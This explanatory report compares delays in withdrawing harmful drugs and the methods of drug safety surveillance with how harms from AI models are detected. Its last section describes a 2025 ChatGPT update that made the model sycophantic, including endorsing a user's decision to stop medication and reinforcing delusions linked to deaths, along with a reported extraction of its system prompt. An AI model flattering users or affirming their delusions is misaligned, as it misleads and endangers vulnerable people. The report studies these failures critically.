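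In 330 cases, or 71 per cent (the paper's abstract gives 72), the best evidence before the withdrawal was anecdotal, mostly case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients. Only 33 withdrawals had evidence from a randomised trial or systematic review. The share that relied on case reports fell from 85 per cent for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35 per cent for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the later group contains only 26 drugs. Weak evidence may explain some of the delay, because people can dispute for a long time whether a handful of case reports shows that the drug caused the harm.

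### Why another review found a delay of one year

The same team found a much shorter delay in *Worldwide withdrawal of medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016). The median time from first report to withdrawal was one year, and the middle half of cases took between 0 and 5.8 years. The review covers only 40 of the 353 products that the team found had left the market in at least one country. Each of the 40 was launched in 1950 or later, and its manufacturer or a regulator had stated that it was being withdrawn from every country where it was sold.

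Both conditions favour quick cases. The first excludes old remedies that doctors had used for decades before anyone published a report. In the larger review, the median falls from six years to three when the analysis includes only drugs launched after 1960.

The second condition keeps disputed drugs off the worldwide list, because a drug that regulators disagree about may be withdrawn in one country after 20 years and remain on sale in another. Companies tend to withdraw a drug everywhere when the case against it is clear, and they can then act quickly. Manufacturers initiated 27 of the 40 withdrawals, and 39 of the 40 were complete within a year of the first withdrawal in any country. Deaths featured in 68 per cent of these cases, compared with 25 per cent in the larger review.

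One year is therefore the typical delay for drugs that everyone eventually agreed to remove. Nobody can tell whether a new drug will fall into that group, so the longer figure is a better guide to what patients can expect. Even that figure excludes harmful drugs that no country has withdrawn. A similar selection probably makes delays look shorter in the best-known AI cases.

### When patients have died

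Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, identified 95 medicines for which a company or regulator cited deaths as a reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 left the market in at least one country within a year of the first reported death and another 12 in the second year. The other 38, or 47 per cent, took longer than two years. The delay between the first reported death and withdrawal did not consistently shorten over 60 years.

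Drugs that killed patients at normal doses were withdrawn an average of four years after the first reported death, compared with 13 years for drugs that killed through overdose. This may be because manufacturers can blame an overdose on how someone used the drug. AI developers can likewise blame harm from misuse on the user.

The researchers recommend that regulators consider suspending a drug while they investigate reports of deaths. Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, left the market temporarily after such reports and returned with new safeguards because its benefits still appeared to outweigh its harms. If a suspended drug proves not to have caused the deaths, patients will have gone without a useful treatment for a time, but the regulator can lift the suspension.

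### Withdrawals and warnings per approved drug

The three reviews include only withdrawn drugs, so they cannot be used to estimate the chance that a new drug will be withdrawn. Lasser and colleagues instead followed 548 drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999. By 2000, 16 had been withdrawn for safety reasons and 45 had acquired a new boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label. Five drugs are in both groups, so 56 drugs, about one in ten, were withdrawn or acquired a boxed warning.

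The researchers used survival analysis to estimate a 4 per cent chance of withdrawal over 25 years and a 20 per cent chance of either outcome.

A later study extended the period to 2009. The Hospitalist reports that it covered 748 drugs, of which 32 were withdrawn for safety reasons and 114 received boxed warnings. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues of 222 drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, they recorded three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings and 59 public safety communications. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs the agency approved early, on preliminary evidence, between 2011 and 2020.

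| Newly approved drugs | Number | New boxed warnings | Safety withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1975–1999 | 548 | 45 drugs (8.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| United States, 1975–2009 | 748 | 114 drugs (15.2%) | 32 (4.3%) |
| United States, 2001–2010 | 222 | 61 warnings | 3 (1.4%) |
| US cancer drugs approved early, 2011–2020 | 52 | 6 drugs (11.5%) | 2 (3.8%) |
| European Union, 2011–2023 | 498 | Not counted | 1 (0.2%) |

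The US groups overlap, so adding them would count some drugs twice. In three of them, boxed warnings outnumber withdrawals by about three or four to one. In Downing's study the ratio is 20 to one, partly because it counts every warning separately, even when one drug received several. Milder measures are even more common. Of the 52 cancer drugs, 33 gained a new entry in the ordinary warnings section of the label.

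The share of drugs withdrawn after a serious problem surfaces is the more useful figure for a comparison with AI. It was 29 per cent (16 of 56) in Lasser's study and 4 per cent (3 of 71) in Downing's. The count of 71 drugs with any major safety action comes from Scientific American's *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*. Downing's rate is lower partly because that count includes safety communications, which often concern lesser risks. According to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, about 5 to 7 per cent of drugs subject to an alert are later withdrawn, while about a third of the alerts in the study led to a restriction on use.

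Lasser and colleagues also found that half of the withdrawals came within two years of launch, which seems to conflict with the ten-year median that the review of 462 products found for drugs launched after 1960. But their study covered only one country and ended in 2000, so a drug launched in 1999 and withdrawn in 2004 would have counted as not withdrawn.

Faster approval may leave more problems to find after launch. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compares drugs approved before and after a 1992 law meant to speed up FDA decisions. With up to 16 years of follow-up, the rate of new boxed warnings or withdrawals was 26.7 per 100 drugs approved after the law and 21.2 per 100 approved before it. The researchers could not establish that the law had caused the increase.

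The European figure in the table is the hardest to interpret. Companies withdrew 42 of the 498 medicines but gave commercial reasons for all except the skin gel. Bouwman and colleagues take the single safety withdrawal as a sign that monitoring plans have been adequate. But some harms may not have surfaced yet, since the newest medicines had been on sale for only about two years. Companies' stated reasons are also unreliable. When European regulators withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone because of liver damage, its manufacturer said it was withdrawing the drug for commercial reasons.

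In *US postmarketed drug removals*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) found the same overlap in the United States. They counted 166 drugs removed between 1955 and 2026, 88 by manufacturers and 78 by the FDA, and note that safety concerns contributed to many of the manufacturers' decisions. Their classification is open to dispute, because they list the painkiller rofecoxib among the drugs that the FDA banned, although its manufacturer withdrew it voluntarily. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* proposes boxed warnings as a better measure of drug safety, because withdrawals are rare and factors other than safety can influence them.

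### Withdrawn in one country and sold in another

Most withdrawn medicines are withdrawn in only some countries. Of the 462 products in the largest review, 43 were withdrawn worldwide, 179 in only one country and 240 in two or more countries but not all. European countries withdrew an average of 6.2 products each and African countries 1.2. Onakpoya and colleagues link the low African figure to weaker regulation, but they did not know where each drug had been on sale, so African countries may have withdrawn fewer drugs because they had approved fewer.

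Countries can differ over a drug for decades, as they have with the painkiller metamizole. The first recorded death was in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a revised label. Such differences can be reasonable, because a reaction may be more common in one population than another, and a cheap drug may be worth keeping where the alternatives cost too much. Commercial interests and a regulator's limited resources can also keep a drug on the market.

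A medicine that has been withdrawn worldwide may remain on the essential medicines lists that countries use to set priorities for their health services. Charles, Onakpoya and colleagues (2019), in *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, checked the lists of 137 countries. All but one included at least one medicine that another country had withdrawn or refused to approve. Eleven of the listed medicines had been withdrawn worldwide, including the antipsychotic thioridazine, which was on 39 lists. Some of the lists were old, however, and a listed medicine may not be in use.

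Some withdrawn drugs later return to the market. The FDA allowed alosetron, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, to return two years after its removal in 2000, but only for women. Tegaserod, which treats the same condition, returned after 12 years with a similar restriction. Someone counting withdrawals in 2001 would have recorded alosetron as permanently withdrawn.

### Rofecoxib, from launch to withdrawal

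The decision to withdraw a medicine can come years after a warning appears, as it did with rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. Merck launched it in May 1999, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*. In 2000 a large trial called VIGOR found more heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib than among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. This could have meant that rofecoxib was damaging the heart or that naproxen was protecting it. The second explanation became the accepted one, and rofecoxib stayed on sale.

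After the withdrawal, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) examined whether the danger should have been clear earlier in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*. They used a cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials to a pooled estimate in date order to show what could have been known at each point. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks. In the complete analysis, patients on rofecoxib had 2.24 times the heart attack risk of the comparison groups (95 per cent confidence interval 1.24 to 4.02).

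AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* reproduces the results by type of comparison. The risk was 2.93 times as high against naproxen, 1.55 times against other anti-inflammatory painkillers and 1.04 times against placebo. These results give only weak support to the theory that naproxen protects the heart, because a statistical test gave no good evidence that the three differed (p = 0.41). The placebo estimate had an interval of 0.34 to 3.12, so it was compatible with a threefold increase in risk as well as with none.

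Placebo trials are a cleaner test because they don't involve naproxen. A later analysis by Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled 30 such trials, all run by Merck, and counted deaths together with heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000* gives the results at four dates.

| Data up to | Months since launch | Risk compared with placebo |
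|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 19 | 2.18 times |
| June 2001 | 25 | 1.35 times |
| April 2002 | 35 | 1.39 times |
| September 2004 | 64 | 1.43 times |

The estimate fell sharply in the first half of 2001, which shows how unstable it was at first. It then stayed close to a 40 per cent increase as evidence accumulated. Merck had run the trials and could have pooled them as they finished. It withdrew the drug in September 2004.

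If the signal dates from the end of 2000, the detection delay was at most 19 months and the decision delay was 45 months, or 70 per cent of the drug's time on the market. A signal only has to be strong enough to deserve investigation, and a large trial with an excess of heart attacks met that standard. It did so even though researchers had not yet ruled out the naproxen explanation, which someone defending the company could cite to date the signal later.

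Charles and colleagues cite an estimate of about 30,000 excess deaths in the United States from coxibs, the class of painkillers that includes rofecoxib. Rofecoxib accounts for only part of that figure.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

For both drugs and AI models, testing before release misses faults that appear only in wide use. Drug companies and AI developers both restrict or amend a product far more often than they remove it. An AI model can also be withdrawn in one country and remain available in another, as happened with metamizole.

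Medicines differ from AI models most in how long the product stays the same. A tablet sold in 1970 contains the same active substance as one sold in 2000, so reports from different decades and countries all count as evidence about one drug. A developer may update a hosted model within months and replace it within a few years. A fault in the old version may be absent from the new one, so reports are harder to combine, and investigators have to establish which version a user had.

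Replacing a model does not necessarily remove the fault. A successor trained on similar data may have the same fault, as may the developer's other models. Drug regulators face a similar problem with related drugs and have handled it unevenly. Lasser and colleagues found that three beta blockers, a class of heart drug, received the same boxed warning about stopping treatment abruptly in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Three others in the class still lacked it when the study ended.

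A model is also easier to repair than a drug. A manufacturer can change a drug's dose, label or permitted users, but altering the molecule makes a new drug that needs new trials. A developer can retrain a model or add a filter and keep the same product on sale. Developers could therefore respond well to every harm and still withdraw fewer products than drug companies do. This makes the drug withdrawal rate of roughly 1 to 4 per cent a poor forecast of how often AI models are withdrawn.

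Harm is also harder to define for a model than for a drug. A drug reaction happens in the person who took a known dose, but a chatbot's effect depends on what the user asked and did next. The victim of a deepfake may never have used the model that produced it. Some of the evidence regulators use for drugs, such as a comparison between people who took the product and people who did not, would miss that victim.

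Delays in withdrawing drugs are more informative than withdrawal rates because they show how long institutions can take to act, even with lists of approved products, published case reports and regulators whose job is to watch for harm. The median delay for drugs launched after 1960 was three years. If AI withdrawals took that long, developers would retire many models before anyone decided to withdraw them.

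## How harmful medicines are detected

Without a large trial such as the one that linked rofecoxib to heart attacks, regulators depend on two kinds of evidence. In spontaneous reporting, doctors, patients and manufacturers tell a regulator when they suspect that a drug has hurt someone. In active surveillance, analysts search the health records of people who took the drug. Spontaneous reporting is older, and health records have so far added little to it. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019, of which only 2.9 per cent rested on epidemiological data. In most of those cases, researchers had used the data to check a signal that first appeared elsewhere.

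### From a patient to a report

Suppose a woman develops liver failure two months after starting a new medicine. Her doctor has to suspect the medicine, even though a virus, alcohol or another drug might explain the illness equally well, and then take the time to report the case.

Health professionals miss some drug reactions and don't report others that they suspect. In a Finnish survey, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, 50 of 132 health professionals said they had not always reported the reactions they suspected. Of the 55 who had never filed a report, 43 said they had never recognised a suspected reaction. Some may not have seen one, but a doctor who mistakes a drug reaction for an ordinary illness would give the same answer.

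Submitted reports go into a national or regional database. The FDA codes each event with terms from a standard medical dictionary so that analysts can count similar cases together. The agency says it used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases, which covered products from vaccines to animal food. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, launched on 11 March 2026. It publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, so outside researchers can see them up to three months sooner. It does not change what companies have to submit, and it still misses cases that nobody reports.

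### Looking for an excess of reports

Regulators receive too many reports to study each one closely, so they use a statistic to decide which to examine first. It compares one drug with all the others in the database. In an invented example, the database holds 100,000 reports, 1,000 of them about drug X.

| | Liver failure | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | *a* = 30 | *b* = 970 | 1,000 |
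| All other drugs | *c* = 200 | *d* = 98,800 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides liver failure's share of the reports for drug X by its share of the reports for all other drugs:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (30 / 1,000) ÷ (200 / 99,000) = 14.85

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a* / *b*) ÷ (*c* / *d*) = *ad* / *bc* = 15.28

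The two are close because liver failure makes up a small part of both rows. If liver failure were as common in reports for drug X as in reports for other drugs, about two of drug X's 1,000 reports would mention it, but 30 do.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues give the thresholds that analysts use most often in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. One rule requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance alone would tend to produce. Another rule requires a minimum of three or five reports and a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely above 1. Drug X passes both easily, with a chi-squared value of 326 and an ROR interval of 10.4 to 22.5. It would have passed the first rule with six reports of liver failure among the 1,000.

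Some analysts combine the rules. *Quarterly persistence as a signal prioritization framework in FAERS* screened the FDA's 2025 data with both the first rule and the interval test, then classed drug-reaction pairs with at least ten reports as more reliable.

The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that a low threshold produces more false alarms than reviewers can handle, while a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real reactions. The choice of threshold affects performance more than the choice between the PRR and similar statistics. To cut false alarms, EMA prefers requiring more reports to requiring a higher ratio, because a drug can cause real harm while raising the risk only modestly. It also notes that flags become less reliable the longer a drug has been on the market, so regulators may want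 to concentrate on newer drugs.

### Why the ratio is not a risk

The table includes only reports, so it leaves out everyone who took drug X without a problem. The 30 cases could have come from 10,000 users or 10 million, and the PRR would still be 14.85. A PRR of 14.85 therefore does not mean that people who take the drug are 15 times as likely to develop liver failure.

The ratio can also change while the drug's danger stays the same. If news coverage prompts 1,000 extra reports of nausea from people taking drug X, liver failure's share of the drug's reports falls from 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent and the PRR drops to 7.4. Coverage of the liver cases would push the ratio up. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* notes that such estimates reflect the reporting process as much as the drug, and recommends repeating an analysis in another country's database to separate the two.

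The ratio still carries some information about risk. EMA cites research in which it correlated with the relative risks found in epidemiological studies. Cutroneo and colleagues describe that correlation as weak and limited to known reactions. They object to the many published papers that use reporting ratios to claim that a drug causes a reaction, or to rank drugs by safety. They call the numerical result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" because, in their view, it becomes a signal proper only after clinical review.

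### Judging whether the drug was the cause

Reviewers first check whether the reaction is new, usually by looking at the official product information, which is an imperfect guide. Cutroneo and colleagues point out that it differs between countries, and even between versions of the same drug, and sometimes lists reactions as a precaution without real evidence that the drug causes them.

The reviewers then read the reports behind the flag. They want enough detail to judge each case, and they look for features the patients share. Several cases that began soon after the first dose and have no other obvious cause are more persuasive than the same number of vague reports. If the cases still suggest that the medicine is causing harm, the regulator can look for further evidence in trials, published studies and health records.

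A single case can start an investigation. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes how the FDA found a published report of an infant whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low. The child was taking nadolol, a beta blocker, for a benign growth of blood vessels. The agency examined how often doctors gave beta blockers to children and how often low blood sugar followed, and combined the results with its own database, other published cases and poison centre records. It then approved a new warning for all beta blockers, covering children and anyone else unable to describe the symptoms.

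### Rare harms and the rule of three

Before anyone can report a reaction, enough people have to take the drug for the reaction to occur. The formula for trial participants also applies to *n* users who each face a risk *r*. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one case, (1 − *r*)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05. When *r* is small, this happens once *rn* is about 3, so

*n* ≈ 3 / *r*.

If a drug harms one user in 10,000, about 30,000 people must take it for a 95 per cent chance of at least one case. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, if *n* people take a drug and none has a given reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 3 / *n*. The European median for ordinary medicines is 1,787 trial participants. If none of them developed liver failure, the risk could still be one in 600. The same arithmetic applies to any product, including an AI model tested on a few thousand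 people.

One case is seldom enough to show that a medicine caused a reaction, and the usual thresholds require at least three. If a reaction affects about one user in 10,000, around 63,000 people must take the medicine for a 95 per cent chance of at least three cases.

### Common illnesses hide more harm

The rule of three assumes that someone will recognise a case when it occurs, which is reasonable for a rare and striking illness but not for one that many people get anyway.

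Suppose 100,000 people take a drug for a year, and it causes ten extra cases of an illness. If the illness is a form of liver failure that would normally affect one of them, doctors will see 11 cases where they would expect one. If the illness is a heart attack and the group would normally have 500, there will be 510. Chance alone moves a count of 500 up or down by about 22 in a typical year, so the ten extra cases would not stand out. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase, a study would need about eight million people taking the drug and eight million not taking it.

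A much larger increase can also escape notice. If the drug raised the risk of a heart attack by 40 per cent, roughly as later analyses found for rofecoxib, the same 100,000 people would have 200 extra heart attacks, 20 times the number of victims in the liver example. But five of every seven heart attacks among them would have happened without the drug, and a doctor with one patient cannot tell which ones. Most of the heart attacks would have an ordinary explanation, such as smoking or high blood pressure, so few doctors would file a report.

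The statistics are also less sensitive here. Even if the reporting ratio matched the true risk exactly, it would be 1.4, below the usual threshold of 2. The interval test would need about 35 or more reports to detect it. Spontaneous reporting is therefore best at finding rare and distinctive reactions, but it can miss a modest increase in a common disease that injures far more people.

### How many reactions go unreported

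The standard estimate of under-reporting of drug reactions comes from a review by Hazell and Shakir (2006), which *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises. The review covered 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reactions detected, for example in hospitals or general practices, with the number reported. A median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85 per cent.

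The spread in under-reporting matters as much as the median, because a regulator that doesn't know the rate for a given drug cannot work out from its reports how many people the drug harmed. If 82 per cent of cases go unreported, the regulator should multiply its count by about six, and if 98 per cent do, by 50.

Even severe drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and its national monitoring programme received reports of 4 per cent of them. Reporting was much better at one Australian centre, where staff had reported 71.6 per cent of 81 severe skin reactions.

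Under-reporting raises the number of people who must take a drug before a harm is noticed. If a reaction affects one in 10,000 users and 15 per cent of cases are reported, about 200,000 people must take the drug for a 95 per cent chance of at least one report, and about 420,000 for the same chance of at least three. A drug for an uncommon disease might never have that many users.

Under-reporting varies between drugs and reactions, so it distorts the PRR as well as the count of reports. If it were uniform, the missing share would cancel out and the PRR would not change. Manufacturers can also distort the evidence. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented incidents in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators.

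Reminding doctors to report adverse drug reactions may not help much. In "Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice", an episode of the podcast *Drug Safety Matters*, the Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann argues that such efforts fail because they ignore what motivates doctors, which is caring for the patient in front of them. He proposes better ways to record reactions in the patient's electronic notes, where the next doctor could also use the information.

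### From a signal to a decision

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), a study in the BMJ, followed 603 potential safety signals that the FDA had identified in its reporting database and made public between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them and 190 (32 per cent) were still open, although nearly all of the signals had been public for at least two years. The FDA had resolved 372 of the 399 signals that were at least three years old.

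Of the 413 published signals that were resolved, 322 (78 per cent) led the FDA to take regulatory action. The action nearly always included a change to the drug's label (319 cases), and in 59 cases the agency issued a public communication.

The high rate of action does not prove that the signals were right. The researchers searched for independent evidence on 82 signals from 2014 and 2015, of which the FDA had resolved 76. They found relevant published research on 57 of these, but at least one study supported the agency's decision for only 17. Either the FDA was acting on evidence it had not published, or, as the researchers suggest, such signals need a fuller evaluation. The count also begins when the FDA announces a signal, so it excludes the time when patients were falling ill and reports were accumulating.

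Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance signal detection methods help detect drug safety issues earlier* describes an EMA study of the EU's pooled database, which found that combining statistical screening with routine monitoring revealed safety problems sooner. Regulators still have to act on what they find. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from first report to withdrawal was three years, a figure that includes European withdrawals.

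### Searching health records with Sentinel

A 2007 law required the FDA to build a system for detecting harm without waiting for reports. The system, Sentinel, mainly uses insurance claims, which record the medicines pharmacies dispense and the diagnoses doctors and hospitals bill for. In April 2024, its main database covered 128.7 million people then enrolled with participating insurers and held 1.3 billion person-years of data in total.

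The insurers keep their own patients' records and convert them to a common format. When the FDA has a question, Sentinel's operations centre sends each insurer the same computer program. The insurer runs it and returns only summary results, which the centre combines.

Insurance claims show how many people took a drug and for how long, which spontaneous reports do not. Analysts can use them to calculate how often an illness follows a drug and compare that rate with the rate among users of a similar drug. For alosetron, the bowel drug that had returned to the US market in 2002 with restrictions, they compared women starting it with women starting eluxadoline, which had no known link to the bowel injury that had led to alosetron's removal. The injury was no more frequent among alosetron users than the label already indicated, and the FDA ended alosetron's special safety programme.

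Analysts can repeat a comparison every few months as new claims arrive, but repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. A single test at the usual 5 per cent level wrongly flags a harmless drug one time in 20. Ten evenly spaced tests of the same growing set of data will wrongly flag it at least once about 19 per cent of the time. One correction is to use a stricter level of about 1 per cent for each of the ten tests, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent.

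Another approach is the sequential probability ratio test, which Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, examined as a tool for automated monitoring. After each batch of data, analysts work out how much better the count of cases fits a harmful drug than a harmless one. If *E* is the number of cases expected from a harmless drug and *O* is the number observed, the ratio for a drug that doubles the risk is

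2^*O* × *e*^(−*E*).

Analysts might raise an alarm once the ratio reaches 16 and drop the concern once it falls to 0.21. These limits give roughly a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real doubling. If analysts expect five cases and observe eight, the ratio is 1.7 and they continue monitoring. If they observe twelve, the ratio is 27.6 and they raise the alarm.

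Sentinel's standard tools now include repeated testing, which the FDA tried out on COVID-19 treatments. This monitoring continues until the data suggest a problem or indicate that the concern needs no further action.

### What Sentinel has and has not caught

According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies, Sentinel had completed 784 analyses since 2016. These had contributed to 12 labelling changes, four safety communications and one product withdrawal. Many of the other analyses were not meant to find a harm. Some measured how widely doctors prescribed a drug. Others helped the FDA conclude that a safety concern needed no action, as 17 studies did between 2022 and 2024.

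Most of this work tested suspicions raised elsewhere. Sentinel can also scan thousands of possible diagnoses for unexpected increases, and the FDA had done this for eight products by December 2025. The 2022 pilot scans covered three drugs. For semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, the software flagged nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea, all known side effects. It also flagged obesity and sleep apnoea, which patients probably already had when they started the drug. For erenumab, which prevents migraine, the flags included headache.

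The scans can therefore find real side effects, but they had not yet uncovered a new one. Sentinel Operations Center reports that only two scans produced alerts that the FDA investigated as possible new signals, and the agency closed both after a preliminary review. Researchers who scanned British general practice records similarly dismissed more than 400 of about 500 statistical flags at the first check. The BMJ study found Sentinel assessments for four of its 76 resolved signals, and none supported the action the FDA had taken. Four assessments are too few to show whether the agency had overreacted or Sentinel had missed something.

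Sentinel's limitations are better documented. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA judged Sentinel's main database inadequate for assessing 134 safety concerns, most of which reviewers had identified before the drug was approved. Excluding pregnancy concerns, the most common reason, in 60 cases, was a lack of clinical details such as laboratory results. In 43 cases, billing codes could not identify a condition well enough. In 25, the records did not cover patients for long enough, mainly a problem for cancers that take years to develop. Insurance claims also omit medicines bought without a prescription.

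When the database is inadequate, the FDA can require the manufacturer to run its own study. The agency is also adding electronic health records, which contain test results and doctors' notes. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* set out a plan for this in 2021, and by late 2025 the linked records covered more than 25 million people. That is about a fifth of the number then enrolled in the main database, so the linked records are less suited to detecting rare reactions.

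In 2026 Sentinel was between versions 2.0 and 3.0. The FDA had told drug companies in December 2025 that under Sentinel 3.0 its own staff would run analyses that contractors had handled. In March 2026 it was still doing market research for the new version, according to SamSearch's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026). That month it also awarded Harvard Pilgrim Health Care a contract worth up to $31.7 million to cover the transition. The contract initially runs until 28 September 2026 and could be extended by one year, according to HigherGov's *Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026).

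## How harms from AI models come to light

No regulator runs a database of harms from AI models like those for medicines. Developers and the public learn of these harms from company records, user complaints, journalists, independent researchers and courts. In the best-documented case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and rolled the update back within five days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were mistaken or unwell. OpenAI explained the problem briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

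### What OpenAI changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier chats and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

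A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share *w* of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4*w*. Training favours the honest answer until *w* reaches about 0.43, and the flattering one after that. Near that point, a small change in the weights would reverse what the model learns.

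The model's hidden instructions, called the system prompt, may also have contributed. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback. The earlier version included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the later one included an instruction to avoid flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites an OpenAI model designer who also blamed unintended effects of the original system prompt.

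### The signals before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which used fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests focused on deliberate misuse but also covered questions about suicide and health.

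Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour forbade it. However, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although Georgetown Law notes that public test sets for it were available. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the model, which it later called "the wrong call".

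A larger A/B test might not have helped, because the test measured whether users liked the answers. Someone whose delusion the model endorses may well press thumbs-up, and the test would count that harm as a success. The testers' doubts were a reason to look more closely before releasing the update on a service with 500 million weekly users, even though they were not clear evidence of harm.

### From rollout to rollback

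OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, but users noticed and, according to Goldman, posted many examples of the model's gushing replies on social media. In the more alarming examples Georgetown Law collected, ChatGPT endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication and told another that they were a messenger from God.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
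| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff monitor usage and feedback, and conclude by Sunday that the model is misbehaving |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finishes after about 24 hours |
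| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its fuller account, including the testers' doubts |

The detection delay was about three days, the decision delay less than one day, and the execution delay about one day. Few medicines have left the market so quickly. The update was easy to detect because the change was sudden and millions of people saw it and could compare the answers with those of the week before. A drug that causes a rare and striking illness is similarly easy to detect. If the same shift had been spread over a year of small updates, no single week's change would have stood out.

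### Delusions, dependence and suicide

Harms that developed gradually took much longer to come to light. In June 2025 the New York Times published an investigation by Kashmir Hill into users whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions. According to Georgetown Law's summary, the chatbot persuaded one man that he was living in a false reality and told him to stop taking prescribed medicines. Another, who had bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, formed a romantic attachment to it and died after charging at police officers with a knife.

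On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide at age 16. He died on 11 April, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that version cannot have played a part. If his parents are right about ChatGPT's role, the rollback did not remove the fault that contributed to his death. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, similarly argues that GPT-4o kept contributing to delusions and suicides after the rollback, though it presents this as an impression rather than a measured effect.

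Seven more suits followed on 6 November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to the Japanese website *Remember Who Did What*, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

| Date | What became public | Months after GPT-4o's launch |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Users complain about the update | 11 |
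| June 2025 | The New York Times reports delusions and a death | 13 |
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue | 15 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its first estimates of users in crisis | 17 |
| November 2025 | Seven more plaintiffs or families sue | 18 |
| June 2026 | Florida becomes the first US state to sue | 25 |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue | 29 |

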